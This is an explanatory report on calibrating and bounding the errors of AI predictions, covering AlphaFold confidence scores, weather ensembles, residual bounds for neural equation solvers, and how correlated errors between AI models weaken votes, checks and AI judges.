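*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) compares AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 on 100 proteins without close relatives in the training data. It examines the confidence score that ranks whole structures, not the pLDDT of each residue. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate. Its confidence correlated with accuracy more strongly than AlphaFold 2's for single chains (0.59 versus 0.44), but less strongly for complexes of several chains (0.72 versus 0.83).

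AlphaFold usually produces five candidate structures and ranks them. AlphaFold 3 ranked the most accurate candidate first only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. The candidates are often nearly identical, so a wrong choice reduced accuracy by only about 0.01 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, although the largest loss was 0.17.

Feldman and colleagues also replaced residues with ones chosen to disrupt the structure. With 20% of residues replaced, AlphaFold 3's average ranking score was still 0.62, above the usual threshold of 0.6 for high confidence. Nobody determined the mutants' real structures, so the experiment can't give an error rate, but it is unlikely that most kept their shape.

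Confidence was also higher when the training data contained a similar structure, with a correlation of 0.51 for the unfamiliar single chains. Feldman and colleagues take this as a sign that the score partly reflects familiarity. If AlphaFold is more accurate on familiar structures, a well-calibrated score should be higher for them too, so this alone isn't a defect. The mutant results are stronger evidence of a problem.

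*Folding the unfoldable 2* (2026) tested sequences that databases list as spurious, meaning they probably aren't real proteins. For those with at most 50 residues, the average pLDDT was 81 with AlphaFold 3, 71 with AlphaFold 2 and 56 with ESMFold. These scores aren't necessarily wrong, because a short sequence might form a simple spiral if someone made it, but a high pLDDT is no evidence that a protein exists. The score is usually a better warning when AlphaFold 3 wrongly predicts structure in a disordered region of a real protein. According to EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, pLDDT in such regions is typically well below 50.

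High confidence in a predicted structure also doesn't mean that predicted changes in that structure are reliable. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 predicted the deformation caused by a mutation no better when pLDDT was at least 90.

Users can convert such scores into probabilities with the recalibration methods described earlier. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) did this for ipTM, AlphaFold's score for how well it has placed several chains relative to each other. Many people read an ipTM of 0.8 as an 80% chance of success. For antibody-target complexes, ipTM ranked predictions very well, with an AUROC of 0.93 at the strictest quality standard, but it had an expected calibration error of 0.33 when read as a probability. Isotonic regression reduced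 this error to 0.01.

The correction was specific to the kind of complex. When Sagadinov and colleagues fitted it on general complexes and applied it to 304 from another collection, the calibration error at the medium standard was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for the raw score. Refitting it on about 30 complexes from that collection was enough to bring the error below the raw score's.

### How a weather ensemble produces a probability

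Weather centres run each forecast many times, and the set of runs is called an ensemble. IFS ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF, starts each run, or member, from a slightly different estimate of the current atmosphere. If 15 of 50 members predict more than 20 millimetres of rain in a town tomorrow, the raw probability is 30%. Estimating the probability of rare events takes more members, because an event with a true probability of 1% will be missing from all 50 members in about 60% of forecasts, even if the ensemble is perfect.

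The probability is accurate only if the members differ from one another as much as the real weather differs from them. An ensemble that omits a source of uncertainty will be too narrow. In *HealDA* (2026), for example, every member of an AI ensemble started from the same estimate of the atmosphere, and the ensemble's spread was too small compared with that of IFS ENS for much of the forecast.

To measure this, forecasters compare the spread with the actual error of the ensemble's average. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026), which also applies conformal methods to ensembles, gives the formula for the spread–skill ratio:

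SSR = √( V / (E − V/M) ),

where V is the average variance among the members, E is the mean squared error of their average, and M is the number of members. The term V/M corrects for the small error that even a perfect ensemble's average has because it contains only M members. Suppose that 50 temperature forecasts have an average variance of 4, which is a spread of 2 °C, and that E is 6.33. Then the ratio is √(4/6.25) = 0.8. A ratio below 1 means that the ensemble is too narrow, and a ratio above 1 means that it is too wide, provided the forecast has little bias.

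A ratio of 1 can still hide local failures. For example, an ensemble might have a spread of 2 °C every day, while its squared error averages 1 on calm days and 7 on stormy ones. If both kinds of day are equally common, the overall average is 4 and the ratio is about 1, but the forecast is too cautious on calm days and overconfident in storms. Multiplying every spread by the same factor can't fix this, because the spread has to vary with the weather. To look for local failures, *Xaurora* (2026) groups the forecasts by their spread and compares spread with error within each group.

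### Rank histograms and current systems

A rank histogram uses the whole ensemble instead of its average. With nine members sorted from coldest to warmest, the observed temperature can fall into ten positions, from below them all to above them all. If the observation is exchangeable with the members, each position is equally likely, so over many forecasts the histogram is flat, with 10% of cases in each position. A U shape means the ensemble is too narrow, because the observation falls outside it too often. A dome means the ensemble is too wide, and a tilt means it is biased.

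*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) applied this test to wind forecasts for the tropical cyclones of 2025. Within the area of the storms' winds, Google DeepMind's AI ensembles GenCast and FGN had U-shaped histograms, and the real wind especially often exceeded every member's forecast. A coastal authority using the raw AI ensembles would therefore have underestimated the chance of extreme wind. IFS ENS had a dome-shaped histogram in the same area, which means its range was too wide.

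Over all kinds of weather, calibration is much better. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports benchmark scores in which the spread–skill ratio of IFS ENS was within a few percent of 1 from the third day onwards for every main variable except near-surface temperature, for which it was 1.97 one day ahead. The paper also presents an experimental AI ensemble with nearly flat histograms. Ten days ahead, the two outermost positions together contained 4.6–5.2% of cases, compared with the 4% expected of a calibrated ensemble. Calibration can also vary with how far ahead the forecast is. The AI ensemble in *FourCastNet 3* (2025) was too wide after six hours and too narrow after a day, and then gradually approached a flat histogram.

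ECMWF also runs an AI ensemble, AIFS. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared it with IFS ENS at weather stations, using a score that rewards both calibration and narrow ranges. The raw AIFS forecasts scored 4.6% worse one day ahead and 3.7% worse ten days ahead. After a statistical correction based on past observations, the one-day difference was significant at only a quarter of the stations, and IFS was better at 71% of those. In the tropics, the corrected AIFS forecasts scored better at every lead time. After correction, then, which ensemble is better depends on the location.

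Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to calibration because new observations arrive every day. A station that receives two forecasts a day provides 730 comparisons a year for each forecast range, and there are thousands of stations. Neighbouring stations and consecutive days are not independent, so this is less evidence than the count suggests. Nobody has to choose which forecasts to check, so the selection problem that made 3/722 useless as an error rate doesn't arise. When a centre upgrades its model, it can run the new version on past dates and recalibrate before release, although an AI model needs dates outside its training data. Extreme events are still scarce. A storm that hits a given town once in 50 years will probably never appear in the AI forecast archive for the town's station.

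### A bound computed from the answer

For some problems, a user can bound the error of one answer without any past cases. Suppose an AI system proposes a solution x̂ to the linear system Ax = b, where A is a known matrix and b a known list of numbers. Structural programs solve systems like this to find how far each point of a frame moves under a load. The true solution x is unknown, but anyone can compute the residual,

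r = b − Ax̂,

which measures how badly the proposed solution fails to satisfy the equations. Since b = Ax, the residual equals A(x − x̂), and so the error is x − x̂ = A⁻¹r. Therefore

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ · ‖r‖.

Here ‖r‖ is the length of the residual, and ‖A⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which the inverse matrix can stretch a vector. If that factor is 5 and the residual has length 0.002, the error is at most 0.01, regardless of who or what produced the solution.

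The error can equal the upper limit. Let A have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.2), so that its inverse multiplies the second coordinate by 5 and leaves the first unchanged. A residual of (0, 0.002) then comes from an error of 0.01, which is the upper limit. A residual of (0.002, 0) comes from an error of 0.002, which equals the lower limit on the error, ‖r‖/‖A‖.

A small residual guarantees a small error only if ‖A⁻¹‖ is not too large. If ‖A⁻¹‖ were 5,000, the same residual would allow an error of 10. Computing the residual takes about n² multiplications for n unknowns, but finding a reliable limit on ‖A⁻¹‖ can take as much work as solving the system. That work is worthwhile when the firm checks many loads on the same frame, because A stays the same and the limit can be reused. As with Freivalds' check, a strict guarantee also has to allow for rounding.

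### Learned solvers of differential equations

Developers train a physics-informed neural network (PINN) to satisfy a differential equation. Its solution ŷ also has a residual, which for an equation y′ = f(t, y) is the difference between ŷ′ and f(t, ŷ). In *Certified machine learning*, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022) derive a rigorous error bound for equations of this type. The bound holds even for inputs outside the training data.

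A simple version shows what such a limit requires. Suppose the residual is never larger than δ, the starting value is exact, and changing y by some amount changes f by at most L times that amount. The error then grows at a rate of at most L times its current size, plus δ, which gives

error at time T ≤ (δ/L)(exp(LT) − 1).

With L = 1 and δ = 0.001, the limit is 0.0017 at T = 1 but 22 at T = 10. Knowing more about the equation can give a much smaller limit. In y′ = −y + g(t), where g is a known function, L is also 1, but the term −y makes any two solutions approach each other. The error therefore never exceeds 0.001, which at T = 10 is 22,000 times smaller than the first limit for the same network and residual.

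Partial differential equations describe how a quantity such as heat varies in space and often in time. For these equations, *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) presents error bounds that combine the residual with a stability estimate, which is a proven limit on how much the solution can change when the equation or its boundary values change slightly. The stability estimate takes the place of ‖A⁻¹‖. To use these bounds, a user needs to know the equation and its boundary conditions, that there is exactly one solution, and a number for how strongly the equation amplifies small changes.

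*A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban, 2025) derives upper and lower limits on the error for two classes of equation, which include those for steady heat distribution and the spread of heat over time. The method works for any approximation whose residual can be evaluated. An answer is accurate enough if the upper limit is below the tolerance, and too inaccurate if the lower limit is above it.

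The residual also has to be small everywhere, because a network can satisfy the equation at 1,000 test points and violate it badly between them. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute a guaranteed limit on the residual over the whole region, and reports tight limits for four well-known equations.

### Assumptions, costs and unfamiliar inputs

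| | Learned estimate (pLDDT) | Ensemble (weather) | Residual bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The new case resembles those used to train and test the score | Members differ from each other as reality differs from them | The equation is known, with a proven limit on how it amplifies errors |
| Cost per prediction | Almost nothing | One full run per member | Bounding the residual, plus mathematical work for each type of equation |
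| On unfamiliar inputs | The score can stay high when the prediction is wrong | Members can agree on a wrong forecast | The bound stays true but can become too wide to use |

The bottom row shows the best reason to prefer a residual bound where one exists. If a network fails on an unfamiliar input, its residual normally grows, so the user sees a wide bound. A learned estimate gives no such assurance, and neither does an ensemble, because its members can share a bias.

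But many problems have no useful bound. In weather forecasting, small differences grow so quickly that a worst-case bound for ten days ahead would be as uninformative as the 22 above. AI weather models also learn from past weather instead of solving a stated equation, so there may be no suitable residual to compute. For such problems, it is sensible to calibrate the spread or the learned score on local cases, and to treat any input unlike them as having no stated bound.

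### When the equation is wrong

A residual bound limits the error relative to the equations, but it does not show whether the equations describe the real object. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) separates two parts of the numerical error. The first is the difference between the network's answer and the exact solution of a discretised system, in which a finite list of numbers replaces the continuous solution. The second is the difference between that system and the original equation. When the equation models a real beam, there is also a difference between the equation and the beam.

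Suppose a network computes the sag of the steel beam as 13.9 millimetres, with a proven numerical error of at most 0.1. If the load is uncertain by 5%, the sag is uncertain by another 0.7 millimetres, because sag is proportional to load. The supports may also move slightly. Suppose that in 90% of the firm's past load tests, with known loads, the measured sag was within 1 millimetre of the equation's exact solution. Adding the three allowances gives 1.8 millimetres, so the real sag should be at most 15.7, which is below the design limit of 16.7. However, this total is not a proven bound, because the 1 millimetre allowance comes from the firm's tests and holds for only about 90% of similar beams.

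If the model instead treats both ends as clamped, it can solve the resulting equation correctly and return 2.8 millimetres, with the same proven error bound of 0.1 millimetres. The bound is correct for the clamped beam, but the answer is 11.1 millimetres too low for the real one. A load test would reveal the mistake.

Comparing predictions with measurements, as Terwilliger and colleagues did for AlphaFold and forecasters do every day, captures numerical and model error together. It can't show which is larger, and therefore what to improve. For the beam, reducing the numerical error from 0.1 to 0.001 millimetres would leave the total error at 1.7 millimetres, so the firm would gain more from measuring the load and the supports.

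## Correlated errors between models

An engineer who has no time for a load test might ask several AI models to check a beam calculation instead. If they all approve it, she will probably trust it more. How much more she should trust it depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

### What three approvals are worth

Suppose three AI checkers each pass 80% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and half of all outputs are right. If the checkers err independently, all three pass a right output with probability 0.8³ = 51.2% and a wrong one with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%. An output that all three pass is then right with probability

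0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 98.5%.

Now suppose that one wrong output in ten passes all three checkers for a common reason, perhaps a factual error that they share. Each checker still passes 20% of wrong outputs overall, so it passes one in nine of the remaining wrong ones. If the verdicts are otherwise independent, all three pass a wrong output with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%. An output that all three approve is then correct with probability 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.101) = 83%. With one approval the probability is already 80%, so the second and third checkers add little. Testing each checker separately would not reveal this, because the individual error rates are the same whether or not the errors are correlated.

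The table gives the probability that an output is right for each number of approvals.

| Approvals | Independent errors | One wrong output in ten fools all three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5% | 83% |
| 2 | 80% | 93% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.2% |

In the right-hand column, an output approved by two of the three checkers is more likely to be right than one approved by all three. A rejection rules out the misleading outputs that every checker approves, and these account for nearly all the wrong outputs that pass unanimously. Adding checkers with the same blind spot would make unanimous approval even weaker evidence. With ten such checkers, an output that passes unanimously has a 52% probability of being right, because few right outputs get all ten approvals, while the misleading ones always do.

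### The effective number of votes

A common way to summarise dependence is to ask how many independent votes would be as informative as the correlated ones. Suppose N votes each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their sum contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average,

σ²(1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

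n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) credits this formula to Leslie Kish, who published it in a 1965 book on survey sampling. For 15 models with a correlation of r = 0.4, it gives 15/6.6, or about 2.3 votes. Adding more models cannot raise this above 1/r, which is 2.5.

The effective number describes the precision of an average, so using it to judge a unanimous verdict can be misleading. In the example with the blind spot, the checkers' verdicts on wrong outputs have a correlation of 0.44, which makes three checkers equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Treating them that way would give a 90% probability that a unanimously approved output is right, but the true figure is 83%.

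Repeated runs of one model are also correlated, even if each run is independent of the others on any given question. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that this correlation comes from differences in difficulty. If p is the model's success rate on a question and p̄ is its average over all questions, then

r = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

In the earlier example of repeated sampling, the model always got 80 calculations right, always got 8 wrong, and had a 60% chance of getting each of the other 12 right on any run. The formula gives r = 0.74 for this example, so five or more runs are equivalent to about 1.3 independent runs.

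As the number of runs grows, a vote settles on the model's most common answer to each question, whether or not that answer is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 13 small open-weight models, most of which had to answer before explaining their reasoning. On school mathematics problems, a single run was right 34% of the time. At least one of 30 runs was right on 54% of the problems, but voting achieved almost none of this possible gain.

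### Independently written programs

Correlated errors were a problem in software engineering long before language models. One proposal for making software reliable was to have separate teams write the same program and decide the output by vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the proposal's main assumption, that the versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, working from the same specification and without communicating. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault,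 especially in geometric calculations.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected under independence. That ratio understates the dependence, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times and roughly three quarters of the 115 expected joint failures involve it. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 consisted of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

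The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents.

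Voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of this improvement came from outvoting the one very poor program, since the other 47 averaged only 173 failures. No failures occurred in 68% of the groups, compared with 56% of single programs (27 of 48). But a group with at least two of those 27 programs avoids failure whatever the third does, and such groups make up 10,296 of the 11,844 without failures. Of the 7,000 groups with at least two faulty programs, only 22% avoided failure.

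Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest-style problems in five languages, using three prompt styles, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Changing the language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as maximum-size inputs, where users probably need a second opinion most.

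### The same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests allow comparisons of many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

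More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies and, where known, shared architectures. A third dataset, in which 20 models rated job applicants' CVs, had the same pattern. Some pairs made almost identical mistakes. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

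The value of agreement depends on both the 60% and how often two models are wrong on the same question. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. They give the same wrong answer on 60% of that 4%, or 2.4% of all questions, so an answer they agree on is right with probability 64 / (64 + 2.4), or 96%. If both are instead wrong on 10% of questions, with the same individual accuracies, both are right on 70%, and the probability falls to 70 / (70 + 6), or 92%.

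Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) combine both effects in one number in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure, CAPA, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected of independent models with the same accuracies:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Two models with 90% accuracy on four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 81.3% of them. If they agree on 90%, κ is 0.087/0.187, or 0.46. κ would be 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The full version of κ uses the probabilities that each model gives to all the options, not just its first choice. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues report that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

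AI judges can also give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, as all nine judges did in a study by Goel and colleagues. The study had 39 models answer questions from a difficult multi-subject exam, both as multiple choice and in free text. The judges, which included some of those 39 models, then marked the free-text answers without an answer key. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

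If a judge approves every answer that matches its own, it also approves the errors it shares with the model, which can inflate the model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and the judge on 80%, with both right on 56% and both wrong on 16%. If 60% of the joint errors match, the judge approves 56% + 9.6% = 65.6% of the answers, overstating the model's accuracy by 5.6 points. Kim and colleagues found such inflation for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company or family. They recommend using ground truth to calibrate each pair of model and judge. The Rogan–Gladen correction for one model therefore shouldn't use the judge's error rates from another model's outputs.

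### A majority of 15 models

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested a majority vote of fifteen models on 305 four-option questions, without internet access. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

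Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is too strong. The average model answered about 75% of the questions correctly. The majority vote did much better, and only four of the 15 models beat it. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones lowered the majority's accuracy, but correlated errors also had a large effect. If 15 models with 75% accuracy erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

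At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models collectively know the answers, but it is weak evidence, because 15 people guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

### Averages of numerical estimates

When models produce numbers, their errors can in principle cancel, as too-high and too-low guesses do in a crowd. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) examined this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* using Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Fifteen open-weight models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 problems.

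The study measures each error in powers of ten and splits it into the model's average error on that problem and each answer's deviation from that average. If the true value is 10,000 and a model's answers centre on 1,000,000, averaging removes the scatter around a million but leaves the result a hundred times too high. The model's average error accounted for a median of 91% of the variance. With a correlation of r = 0.906 between them, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1 independent answers. Averaging 30 answers lowered the error by a median of 1.7%, but would have lowered it by 74–79% if the answers had been unbiased on each problem. Individual answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 of them are equivalent to about 1.7 independent answers.

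Letting the models discuss their answers made them agree without making them much more accurate. In groups of five copies of one model, the spread of the estimates fell by 93% over three rounds, while the total improvement over a single answer was 2.1%. An error bar based on the spread after such a discussion would be far too narrow. These models had at most 72 billion parameters and could not reason at length, so the size of the effect may differ for current frontier systems.

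Models can also be overconfident about the same tasks. In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, three models predicted whether they would succeed at each of 100 tasks before starting work. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Most must have been predictions of success, since Gemini's estimates averaged 99%. The 13% is lower than any of the models' success rates, so a shared prediction probably counted as right only if it held for all three models' attempts. When instructed to look for bugs in finished patches, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those agreements were right. The prompt and the timing both changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prompt alone. These results concern shared predictions of success, which are different from several models finding the same solution.

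### Why models err together

Shared training data is the obvious explanation for correlated errors, and some evidence links them to models' shared origins. On the Hugging Face questions, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a company raised it by about 7. On the Fermi problems, however, models of the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped by capability more than by company, but their measure also counted agreement on right answers, so accurate models would have grouped together even if their errors were independent.

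Hard questions can also produce correlated errors without any shared data. Many people and many models will choose a wrong option that looks right, so even unrelated test-takers would agree on wrong answers more often than Kim and colleagues' baseline predicts, because it assumes that models choose among wrong options at random. The students in the 1986 experiment had far less reading in common than today's models do, but they still made the same geometric mistakes. Unclear specifications have a similar effect. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, two of the 15 conditions did not specify which of two equivalent angles the program should compare with a limit, and rounding made the results differ. In the Colombian law test, some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received.

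The remaining explanation is that the answer key is wrong. If two models both give the true answer to a question with a wrong key, they appear to share a mistake. This effect grows as the models become more accurate. Suppose two models err independently, choose at random among three wrong options when they err, and are graded with a key that is wrong on 5% of the questions. If both have a true accuracy of 70%, they will give the same answer on 43% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If both have a true accuracy of 95%, this rises to 91%. Part of the trend towards similar errors in better models could therefore come from wrong keys.

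Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain most of the correlation. In the Fermi study, an audit flagged 5.5% of the problems as possible key errors, and removing them changed the models' average error per problem by only 5.3%. Ron and colleagues also traced the shared failures to specific faults in the programs. In the law test, one of the hardest questions had the answer option "thirty percent (10%)", but this was the only flawed item the researchers reported.

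Shared errors make agreement between models weaker evidence that a new output is correct, whether the errors come from training data or from hard questions. A wrong answer key, however, makes the models' agreement look less reliable in a firm's records than it is. The firm should therefore re-examine the archived cases in which all its models gave the same supposedly wrong answer before it lowers its confidence in the models.

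### Calibration cases from the same template

Errors can also be correlated within a calibration set. Suppose the firm has 300 archived outputs, ten from each of 30 templates. If two outputs from the same template have a correlation of 0.3 in whether they are wrong, each group of ten is equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 independent cases, and the whole set is equivalent to about 81.

Treating the 300 outputs as independent would make the bound too tight. If all 300 were right, the firm would calculate an upper limit of 1.0% on the error rate at 95% confidence. With 81 cases, the limit is 3.6%. Even this is an approximation, because the exact binomial bound assumes independent cases and the correlation cannot be estimated from a record without errors. The cautious choice is to count each template as one case, which gives a limit of 9.5%.

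Collecting more outputs from the same templates is of limited use, because even a thousand from each would be worth at most 30/0.3 = 100 independent cases. With new templates, the firm could get the equivalent of 300 independent cases from 111 templates with ten outputs each, or from 300 templates with one output each. The second option requires checking only 300 outputs instead of 1,110, so it is usually better, unless setting up a template costs much more than checking an output.

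To build a conformal interval, the firm can draw one calculation at random from each of the 30 templates and use their errors as the calibration set. This works if new calculations come from new templates that are exchangeable with the old ones. Thirty errors are enough for a 90% interval, which would use the 28th smallest error, but coverage would vary considerably from one archive to another.

### Calibrating on the pattern of votes

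The simplest remedy for correlated checkers is to measure how often past outputs with each pattern of votes were right, which does not require assuming independence. In the example with the blind spot, an archive of 500 outputs would contain about 153 with three approvals, of which 128 were right, and about 103 with two approvals, of which 96 were right. The firm could calculate the 83% and 93% accuracy rates directly from these counts.

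The recalibration method has to allow for this reversal. Isotonic regression on the number of approvals would merge the two groups and assign 87% to both. It would also be better to track which checkers approved, since two approvals from models of different companies may be stronger evidence than two from the same company. The archive could cover only a small fraction of the 32,768 possible approval patterns for 15 checkers, so the firm could fit a model with a few terms, such as one for each company and one for unanimous approval.

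This remedy makes the stated probability accurate without making the checkers any better. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) calculate a limit on what voting can achieve in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. They assume that every model has accuracy α and errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and that the scores of any two models have correlation ρ. Even with infinitely many models and the best possible rule for combining their votes, the error rate is

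Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models with 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.4, this is 9%. With ρ = 0.1 it is 0.4%. (The correlation of the hidden scores is not the same as the correlation r between the errors themselves.)

### Choosing models that err differently

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the best group of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a weaker model that makes different mistakes can be more useful than a more accurate one. They propose building the group one model at a time, always adding the model whose answers provide the most new information about the truth. On medical questions, a multi-subject exam and film reviews, this method consistently did better than choosing the most accurate models for the same number of queries. All three tests used yes-or-no judgements,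 which are simpler than most technical work.

The Fermi study is less encouraging about mixing models. A mixture of five models with similar accuracy had an error 6.6% lower than those models achieved in groups of their own copies, but it did no better than the best of the five. None of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič scored was significantly better than the most accurate model in a group of its own copies. How well a mixture of five did depended almost entirely on the accuracy of its members and hardly at all on the correlation between their errors.

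A firm should therefore start with the most accurate model it can afford and add others only if their accuracy is close. It can then use its archive to find which of these models are wrong on different cases. This comparison requires many wrong outputs. If two models are each wrong on 5% of 500 cases and their errors are independent, only about one shared error is expected, so a few cases will decide the result. The comparison can be worth the effort, because pairs of models in the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues differed widely in how much their failures overlapped.

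### Adding a different kind of check

A check that doesn't depend on a language model can catch mistakes that all the models share. In the example, an output approved by all three AI checkers has an 83% probability of being right. With a fourth AI checker that has the same blind spot, the probability for a unanimously approved output would be slightly lower, at 80%. If the firm instead adds a check that also passes 80% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, but errs independently of the AI checkers, passing it would raise the odds that the output is right from about 5 to 1 to about 20 to 1, or 95%. Even a crude independent check that passes 95% of right outputs and half of the wrong ones would raise the probability to 91%.

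An additional check has to be able to detect a mistake the models share. If all the models wrongly treat a beam's ends as clamped, their answer will match that of an exact solver for the clamped beam and will also pass a unit check. An engineer who compares the assumed supports with the construction drawing would quickly catch the error.

Tests that a model writes for its own code can fail in the same way. A model that confuses the two circles may also use the wrong one to compute the expected results, so its program will pass. A better test would use three points whose smallest circle is known in advance, or compare the program with a slow search over many possible circles. The firm should then measure how often the new check passes outputs that all its models wrongly approved, because the check's overall error rate could be very low even if it misses those errors.

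## Testing a bound and keeping it valid in use

A calibration set is a poor test of a bound, because the firm chose the bound to fit that set. An acceptance test needs outputs that weren't used to build the score or choose the threshold. They should come from the current model and from the work the bound will cover. Whoever supplies the ground truth shouldn't see the stated confidence, since a reviewer who sees "99%" may look less carefully.

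Before the test, the firm writes down its claim, the number of cases and the result that would count as a failure. Afterwards it reports:

- the coverage or error rate overall, with its uncertainty
- the same figure for each group it named in advance
- the typical width of the intervals, or the share of outputs accepted
- a reliability diagram, if the system states probabilities
- all of these by date

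The test should check the width of the intervals as well as their coverage, because an interval from zero to a kilometre covers the true value for every beam but is useless. Checking coverage within a group takes more cases than people expect. With 100 cases, a group whose true coverage is 85% will pass a test for 90% coverage more than half the time. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, so with ten groups the firm should apply Bonferroni's correction and test each at the 0.5% significance level instead of 5%.

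A simple coverage test can expose a wrong assumption. Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, predicted how much text an AI agent's next action would consume and set an upper limit on each prediction. Limits that assumed normally distributed errors covered 92% of real cases instead of the intended 95%, while limits from split conformal prediction covered 95.2%. Certified methods can also fail on new data. When Brom tried thresholds with statistical lower bounds on new items from outside the original data, they kept the promised accuracy in four of six cases. *Learn then Test* was among the methods that failed.

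### 431 of 500

Suppose the firm tests its 90% intervals on 500 new calculations and finds that 431 (86.2%) contain the true value. Whether this is a bad result depends on which claim the firm is testing.

The margin in use, plus or minus 8%, is claimed to cover 90% of calculations. If it did, the standard error of the coverage measured on 500 cases would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. The measured coverage, about 86%, is 2.8 standard errors below 90%, and a result at least this low would occur only about 0.4% of the time if the claim were true. The margin is too narrow, and its true coverage is probably between 83% and 89%.

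The other claim is that the procedure, which calibrates on 99 cases and then issues intervals, covers 90% on average. Its coverage also varies by about 3 points depending on which cases are in the calibration set. This raises the standard error to 3.3 points, so the result is only 1.2 standard errors low. A sound procedure would produce a result this low about 13% of the time. With 1,000 calibration cases, that chance would be under 2%, and the firm would have good reason to suspect that something had changed.

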